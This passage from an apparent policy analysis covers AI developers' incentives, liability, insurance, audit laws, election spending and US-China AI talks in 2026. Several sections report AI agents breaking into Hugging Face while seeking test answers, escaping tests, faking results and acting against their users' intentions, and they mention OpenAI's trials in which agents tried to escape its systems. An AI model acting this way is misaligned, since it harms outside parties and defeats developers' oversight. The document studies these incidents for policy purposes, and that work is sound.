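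OpenAI cites its August pause as evidence that it will slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough. California says the company has not been candid, alleging that it had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, so some may have seemed too minor to publish.

All three motives favoured caution after 21 July, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Some OpenAI staff knew of serious failures in May and June, but the company made its largest sacrifices only after an outsider had been harmed and the public knew. This suggests that outside consequences mattered a great deal, but it is not conclusive, because senior leaders also learned in July how serious the problem was. A better test would be a serious failure that a developer's leaders knew about and the public did not, but outsiders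 could observe such a case only with access to the company's records.

### Whether safety work can remove useful warnings

Developers spend more on safety after an embarrassing incident, and legislators are more willing to act. Safety work that prevents visible failures but leaves deeper ones in place could therefore reduce the pressure on both. Some of this work may also replace work that developers would soon have paid for themselves. The danger would be greatest if later systems could do irreversible harm, because all the useful warnings would have to come from earlier ones.

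Suppose agents would cause ten visible incidents, and each has a 5% chance of prompting a reform that halves a 4% risk of catastrophe. The chance of reform is then about 40%, and the average risk of catastrophe is 3.2%. A training method that prevents nine of the incidents cuts the chance of reform to 5% and raises the average risk to 3.9%. To make up for the lost warnings, the method would also have to reduce the risk of catastrophe directly, by about 18%.

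The 2026 incidents support the first step of this argument. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI accepted more expensive safeguards after the attack. Nuclear power supports the next step, because American regulators are cutting inspections partly because inspectors now find so little.

But a failure is useful as a warning only if someone who can act learns of it and understands it. The incidents inside OpenAI in May and June led at most to repairs, and Anthropic's breaches went unreported for up to three months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The number of failures seems to matter less than whether outsiders hear about them and how serious they look. In the example,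 the chance that each incident prompts reform could matter as much as the number of incidents.

The argument therefore applies mainly to work that trains away visible misbehaviour. Monitoring and investigation instead reveal hidden failures. OpenAI found new weaknesses by having agents try to escape from its own research systems, without waiting for an attack on another company. Such trials can replace some of the warnings that would be lost as models behave better, but only if people outside the developer learn the results.

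Leaving failures in place to provoke reform would also risk other people's safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers and did limited damage, but more capable agents with other aims might do more. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning that might be the last.

METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. The August investigation fell short of this. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry while imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their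 report noted otherwise. The reader wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, and thought legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for serious incidents.

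## Liability, insurance and audits for AI developers

After the July attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing, so the threat of damages did little to make OpenAI pay for what its agents had done. Scholars have proposed stronger liability rules, compulsory insurance and fees on training runs. Lawmakers in Illinois, California, New York and the European Union have so far relied mainly on disclosure, audits and fines. These measures differ in how much the party that could have prevented the harm has to pay for it.

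### What a victim has to prove

Someone harmed by an AI system in the United States can usually sue for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed in it, and that the failure caused a loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that courts judge defendants by what would have been reasonable, which can be a stricter standard than industry custom. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tug companies supplied radios. An AI developer likewise could not excuse skipping a cheap and effective test on the grounds that its rivals skipped it too.

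Most of the evidence about what a developer tested and knew is in its own files. Causation is even harder to prove, because several parties usually contribute to the harm. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers, causing a $100 million loss. One company (the developer) trained the model, and another (the deployer) built the agent and decided what it could access. The hospital has to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, but the criminal might have used a rival's model instead. If investigators can only narrow the source to three equally likely models, each from a different developer, the hospital cannot show that any one developer more probably than not caused the loss, because the chance for each is one in three. A court may also treat the criminal's deliberate act as the real cause unless the developer should have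 foreseen it.

Even a hospital that proves all this may collect little from the developer. If the court divides $100 million in damages by fault and assigns 70% to the criminal, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer, the developer owes $10 million. It would then have no financial reason to spend $15 million on a safeguard, even one certain to prevent the attack. Some states instead let a victim collect the whole sum from any one defendant. The developer might then have to pay all $100 million if the criminal has disappeared and the deployer is bankrupt.

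Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation and medicine to propose that developers document their safety work thoroughly, so that others can check their claims and determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Such records would make carelessness easier to prove. If developers expect this to help people sue them, they are unlikely to keep the records voluntarily, so record-keeping would have to be compulsory. Logs of customers' activity might reveal which model a criminal had used, but records of testing would not.

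Trout (2024) goes further and argues that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for the most extreme AI risks, largely because they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A victim would not have to prove carelessness or decide which of several companies to sue. But deployers would have less reason to be careful, and they can often reduce the danger more cheaply than the developer can, for example by giving an agent access only to a hospital's appointment book when it doesn't need the rest of the network. Exclusive liability is therefore more suitable for disasters that only the developer could have prevented than for ordinary accidents with agents.

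Like workers' compensation, liability does not require officials to choose the precautions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil, presents this as an advantage over prescribing safety standards from a distance. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid for most of the harm.

### Damage that no developer could pay for

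*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, May 2026) works through an example from Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy. In the example, a criminal uses a developer's model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The developer is worth $800 billion, so even if it handed over everything, 84% of the damage would go unpaid.

Baker thinks the developer could pay much less than its market value, because a good part of that value is goodwill that would vanish in the disaster. He assumes it would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, which would leave 92% of the damage unpaid. If the attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $40 million.

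The gap matters less than these figures suggest if the first precautions are the most effective. In one version of Baker's model, the developer spends $13.3 million and cuts its own expected loss from $40 million to $8.7 million. It stops there because another dollar of spending would save it less than a dollar. The socially optimal amount is $35.2 million. By the same formula, the extra spending of roughly $22 million would prevent about $100 million of expected harm to the public. Baker adds that spending forced by regulation may reduce risk less per dollar than voluntary spending.

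The probability and the effectiveness of the spending are assumptions, so the model does not show how much any real developer should spend.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. It is modeled on the state associations through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. A version of the proposal published in Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

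Suppose five developers could each pay $400 billion. Together they would cover $2 trillion of Baker's $5 trillion, or 40%. The developer at fault would still lose no more than $400 billion, so its incentive would hardly change. But each of the other four could lose $400 billion through a rival's mistake. If each rival poses a one in 10,000 risk, a developer's expected loss is $40 million per rival, which gives it a reason to watch the others.

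American nuclear operators have a similar reason to watch one another, and they created an institute that can inspect every plant. AI developers would need comparable access to one another's unreleased models, which they guard closely. A single catastrophe could also bankrupt every developer in the scheme, including the careful ones.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's proposal deals with the same shortfall by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. An earlier AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), describes it as a legal change that would let people sue AI companies over nearly catastrophic disasters. Courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to reflect the much larger harm that the same failure could have caused.

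Baker's figures illustrate how large these damages would have to be. The developer avoids paying for $4.6 trillion of the damage, which at a probability of one in 10,000 is an expected $460 million. Suppose the same weakness has a 2% chance of causing a smaller incident that does $50 million of harm. If the court added punitive damages of $23 billion in that case, the developer would expect to pay 2% of that, or $460 million. With the $40 million it already expected to lose, that makes the full $500 million. The developer would also be able to pay the $23 billion.

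The method depends on near misses being fairly common. If the smaller incident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $460 billion, more than the developer could pay. A catastrophe without any earlier incident would lead to no punitive damages.

The interview also discusses whether disagreement about AI risk would make the proposal ineffective. In the example, a jury would award $230 million if it put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, and $230 billion if it put the risk at one in 1,000. Developers would find it hard to plan around awards that varied so much. Averaging many experts' estimates could narrow the range, but courts would have no record of past catastrophes to check the average against.

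American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of $23 billion would be 460 times compensation of $50 million.

Developers could also avoid the punitive damages by training their models not to cause small incidents, without making a catastrophe less likely. And the damages depend on the victim suing, which Hugging Face chose not to do after the July attack, a near miss of roughly this kind. The prospect of a very large award might have changed that decision.

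### Insurance and fees on training runs

A legislature could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, but Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care only if insurers can observe it. Trout, who has a scholarly interest in this approach, also has a commercial one because his employer insures AI risks.

Some precautions against AI harm are easy to observe. For example, before covering an AI agent that handles payments, an insurer could check how much money the agent can move without a person's approval, much as boiler inspectors checked for overloaded safety valves.

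Many companies use the same few AI models, so their losses may come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the companies use one model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It may reasonably set a low limit on coverage or exclude AI losses from its ordinary policies.

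An insurance exclusion for AI losses may improve safety, because a business that has to bear those losses itself has more reason to limit what its AI agents can do and to pay more for a reliable model. But the exclusion doesn't help outsiders if the business that harmed them cannot pay.

No private insurer could pay $5 trillion, so for risks on that scale Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer through a compulsory AI Disaster Insurance Program. Every developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. Independent experts would help estimate the risk.

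A fee avoids the main weakness of liability because the developer pays it whether or not a disaster happens. With Baker's numbers, the fee for the uncovered damage would be $460 million, and a developer that halved its risk would save $230 million. Nobody would have to prove causation, and the developer would already have paid the fee if a disaster later bankrupted it.

The fee is hard to set. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. Effective compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how careful a developer is. If two developers trained models of the same size and one spent far more on safety, a fee based only on compute would charge them equally, just as American compensation insurers charged small factories about the same whatever their safety record. The fee would discourage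 large training runs without rewarding precautions. Discounts for safeguards would help, but only if experts agreed that those safeguards were effective.

### What the new laws require

Recent laws on frontier AI emphasize disclosure more than compensation for harm. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California's SB 53 (2025), New York's amended RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks, disclose how they manage them and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

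Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It was the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously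 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

In Illinois, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

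Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, with most categories requiring death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour fell into this last category, and whether it did could be disputed at length.

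The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and the money goes to the state, not to victims. The bill preserves victims' existing rights to sue but gives them no new ones.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent violation. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the larger Illinois fine.

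Even a fine that large might not deter a firm in a close race from skipping safety tests. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each gained $2.5 billion by skipping three months of tests. If a $1.5 billion fine were guaranteed, the gain would fall to $1 billion, but a 20% chance of the fine would reduce the expected gain by only $300 million. The Commission can also make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than the fine.

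A regulator can impose a fine before anyone is hurt and without tracing a particular injury to a particular model, which gives fines an advantage over damages. But unlike damages, a fine depends on which duty the developer broke rather than on the harm.

### Who pays the auditor

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, auditors must register before carrying out any audit the law covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest, and the public can report misconduct. The state can remove auditors that break the rules.

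SB 813 covers more specialised auditors, called independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for them by January 2028. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone later sues a developer, the fact that it was audited is relevant but does not settle the case.

An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a developer with a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a victim would have needed evidence to overcome. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a similar proposal by Ball, in which private bodies licensed by the government would set standards. Developers that chose to meet those standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

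Such protection could make a voluntary audit worth buying. If a developer expected to pay $50 million a year in damages and certification would halve that, it would gain from any certificate that cost less than $25 million a year, including the precautions needed to earn it. Under good standards, those precautions could prevent more harm than the lighter liability encouraged, but under weak ones the developer would save the same amount and the public would get little. Developers would also prefer the most lenient standard-setter, so the result would depend on whether the government withdrew licences from lenient ones.

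In both Illinois and California, AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors. Both states forbid making the payment depend on the result, and Illinois also forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, issuing it would cost the auditor about $3 million in expected profit. If there is a 5% chance that somebody would discover the omission were the auditor to stay silent, it has a financial reason to be honest only if discovery would cost it more than $60 million. California's register raises that cost, because an auditor that loses its registration loses all its covered work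 in the state.

Auditors have a financial reason not to offend the developers who pay them, and the small number of frontier developers makes that reason stronger. An auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its business if one left. An auditor with many clients in other industries would lose a smaller share. Demand for audits may also grow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

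The rules on later employment also became weaker. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions a bar only during the audit, so an auditor could hope for a job with the company afterwards.

A public agency could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a charge on developers. Illinois's bill already does part of this by making large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. Insurers could also hire the auditors, as boiler insurers hired inspectors, and would lose money if an auditor missed a serious defect. That would work only if the insurer had enough of its own money at risk.

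Independent auditors can do little without access to a developer's models and documents. Illinois auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but developers can make them read it on the premises and restrict their notes. A framework from Anthropic would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and let them publish their own judgment of the risk. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these terms and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a power to block the release of models that fail. A developer about to launch a product would have a much stronger incentive to avoid a blocked release than a $1 million fine.

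The table shows whether each of the main instruments would give developers a financial reason to reduce the harm from each of the five AI problems.

| Problem | Liability for harm | Damages for near misses | Insurance or risk-based fees | Audits | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that customers notice | Useful, but lost sales already provide much of the incentive | Seldom needed | Workable, because frequent claims give insurers data | Add little | Seldom apply |
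| Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions | Strong if logs identify the agent and the victim sues | Well suited to incidents like the July attack | Promising, because insurers can inspect an agent's permissions | Can check monitoring | Depend on which incidents the law covers |
| Misuse by third parties | Weak if the criminal could have used another model | Possible after a limited attack | Hard to price | Can check known safeguards | Do not require a victim to prove causation |
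| Hidden misalignment | Weak until it causes traceable harm | Only if it first causes a smaller incident | Cannot reward care that insurers cannot measure | No better than the available tests | Can punish false statements, but not unknown flaws |
| Loss of control over more capable systems | Covers a small fraction of the harm | Depends on earlier incidents that a developer could pay for | A fee could work, but the estimate of risk would be very uncertain | Can check promises, not whether the methods will work | Too small unless regulators can also block release |

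## Who supports and who opposes AI safety laws

Any power to block unsafe AI models would require legislation. Olson's theory implies that the few companies that would bear the cost of such a law will oppose it harder than the many people it protects will support it. In 2026, however, AI companies and their executives funded both sides of the debate, and voters turned against the industry.

### What each party stands to gain or lose

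The table applies public choice theory to a law that would make frontier developers test their models, submit to audits and delay unsafe releases.

| Party | Likely cost | Possible gain | Ability to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Audits and delayed sales | The same limits on their rivals | High |
| Smaller developers | Little if exempt, heavy fixed costs if not | Time to catch up | Moderate, through trade groups |
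| Open-model developers | Possibly the most, since they cannot control a published model | Little | High for large companies |
| Investors | Later profits | Less risk of a ruinous accident | High |
| Auditors and insurers | Liability for their mistakes | New customers | Moderate |
| AI companies' employees | Slower growth in the value of their shares | Protection when they report dangers | Moderate, because they are hard to replace |
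| The public | Later or dearer services | Less risk of disaster | Low |

Workers outside the AI companies organise well, but mostly over their own jobs. In September 2026 California passed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill and the business group CalChamber led the opposition. Both sides had a lot to gain or lose, so this was interest-group politics in Wilson's terms. Laws against catastrophic risk have no comparable organised membership behind them, so they depend more on campaigners and ambitious legislators.

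### How California's bills changed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

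Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement but kept the parts that cost developers least. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* lists these parts as published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed the bill.

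Audits returned to California legislation in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, but these bills only set rules for auditors. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate California standard.

OpenAI opposed a bill with a compulsory audit and later supported one with a voluntary audit. Because the bills differed, its switch is weak evidence that its view of regulation had changed. Better evidence is that it urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements on the day Newsom signed the laws.

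Newsom changed his position more than OpenAI did. Nine days after signing, he ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the order also raised the possibility of auditors inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch". The kill switch would be a version of the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years earlier.

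### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with opposite motives can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists made the public case, and politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. But the two groups disagreed about enforcement, since a ban that also stopped illegal sales would have ruined the bootleggers.

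In AI policy, safety campaigners most resemble the Baptists, who support a law on moral grounds. Auditors could be among the bootleggers, who support it because they profit from it, since California will bar unregistered auditors from the work its register covers. Developers could be too, if a law hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. The campaign against regulation has equally mixed motives. Investors supply much of its money, while its public arguments are often about small businesses or competition with China.

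A rule can be good even if some of its supporters expect to profit from it. Insurers who expected to sell more policies supported workers' compensation laws, and the laws still gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. Yandle's account is most useful for examining a law's details, where the allies' interests diverge. For example, campaigners want auditors who will embarrass careless developers, while the developers paying for the audits want to avoid embarrassment.

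Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends policy towards its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

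These are experts' opinions, so they do not show how often companies succeed. It is also hard to tell capture from legitimate advice, because developers know more than legislators about what is technically possible. Governments similarly relied on chemical companies' technical knowledge when they negotiated limits on CFCs.

### Why large developers support some rules

Large developers may support AI safety laws because they want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 2% for one earning $500 million. Stigler's theory suggests the larger company would welcome the expense.

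The exemptions in recent bills are evidence against the idea that large AI companies support safety laws to burden start-ups. California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also varies its requirements with a developer's size. One of its sponsors said that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company trying to burden start-ups would want a much lower threshold. It would also prefer 50 different sets of state rules, since companies with large legal departments can handle them most easily, but technology companies have lobbied for a single national standard.

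Another reading is that developers who already pay for safety work want their competitors to pay for it too. In the earlier example of a two-firm race, each firm would gain $0.5 billion from a law that forced both to run the safety tests, even though neither would run them alone. This reading fits Anthropic's support for SB 53, because a developer that already publishes a safety framework pays little more when the law requires one. It also explains why a developer might want rules for rivals of its own size.

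Neither reading explains OpenAI's support for a law that requires no audit. A company may also support a mild law to make a strict one less likely. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $400 million a year. If backing a $50 million law cut that chance to 20%, and the milder law passed otherwise, its expected annual cost would fall from $200 million to $120 million. This motive probably became stronger after the July attack on Hugging Face made strict laws more likely.

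For the largest developers, the evidence favours the second reading over the first, but it would look the same if they only wanted to avoid stricter laws. Their positions on compulsory audits with public results, or on a power to block releases, would be a better test, because a developer that only wanted to avoid strict laws would oppose both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory outside tests and a power to block releases, which is hard to explain as a preference for the mildest available law.

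### Election spending in 2026

Investors and executives funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

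| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The 85% rate is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

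Such spending can be cheap for a company. If a law would cost it $500 million a year, a $25 million donation breaks even if it raises the chance of a one-year delay by five percentage points. Spending against one legislator may also discourage others. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his congressional primary in June after Leading the Future campaigned against him.

But that victory also brought setbacks for the donors. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI's employees, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a Republican senator in South Carolina lost a normally safe seat despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a closely linked group. Most Republicans the AI super PACs backed also lost, according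 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won across the country, so AI money may have made little difference to these results.

Even a winning candidate may not support the policies a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

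The public was less passive than Olson's theory would suggest, largely because of data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centres shaped key races. People who live near data centres can see them and organise against them, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good.

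Public anger about smog helped get lead out of petrol, but anger about data centres is less closely connected to AI safety. A legislator can satisfy angry neighbours by limiting construction, which doesn't make models safer.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Developers who lose in a state legislature can ask Congress to override the result. This pre-emption would give companies one set of rules and, if the federal rules were weak, free them from the strictest state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's assumptions. About $561 billion of it would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

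Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 a House draft proposed a three-year ban. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That same month the White House offered to support online safety laws in return for pre-emption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). This is a form of vote trading, in which legislators who care most about protecting children online might accept a limit on state AI laws that they would otherwise reject.

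President Donald Trump has put pressure on states over their AI laws without a new federal statute. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits against it (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

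As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The November elections weakened supporters of this approach in Congress. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now proposes making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed. A federal minimum would give companies less reason to accept new duties, because they would still face different rules in different states.

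At a December debate, a trade-group representative argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Utah bill's author replied that three years without state laws would be a very long time in AI.

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome determined opposition, and 67 to overcome a president's veto, so blocking a law is still much easier than passing one. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have also reportedly lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

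The strongest bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

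### Promises to slow down

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty. In the example of two firms in a race, each would still gain $2.5 billion by breaking a promise to run the tests.

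The accord could change companies' incentives indirectly, because a company that publicly promises safeguards and does not provide them may give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to accuse it of deceiving customers. But executives can cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, which would make binding rules less likely.

Amodei had proposed more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September: outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The evaluators could make it harder for a company to deal privately with failures like those at OpenAI in May and June, and riskier to hide them, but releasing a model first would be as profitable as before.

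Coordination on pace would change that, but only if companies could not cheat. Rivals who agree to delay products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Amodei's proposal does not look like an attempt to hold back smaller companies, because the leaders would lose the most from a limit on the most capable models, and others would have time to catch up. However, a company gives up very little by proposing a limit that nobody expects its rivals to accept.

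Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Many of them own shares that would lose value if a slowdown reduced their employer's sales, so financial self-interest does not easily explain their position. The letter imposes no penalty on companies that ignore it, but a developer that ignores its researchers may lose them to a competitor. The protests over Brockman's donation suggest that employees can change what an executive does. It is less certain that they could make a company delay a profitable model.

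### The United States and China

American companies often argue that slowing AI development would help China. The U.S. and Chinese governments have started to discuss shared risks, but not a common limit on development. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

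Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the warning channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this would not affect competition between the two countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will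 Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, while the United States had not published its own account a day later (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

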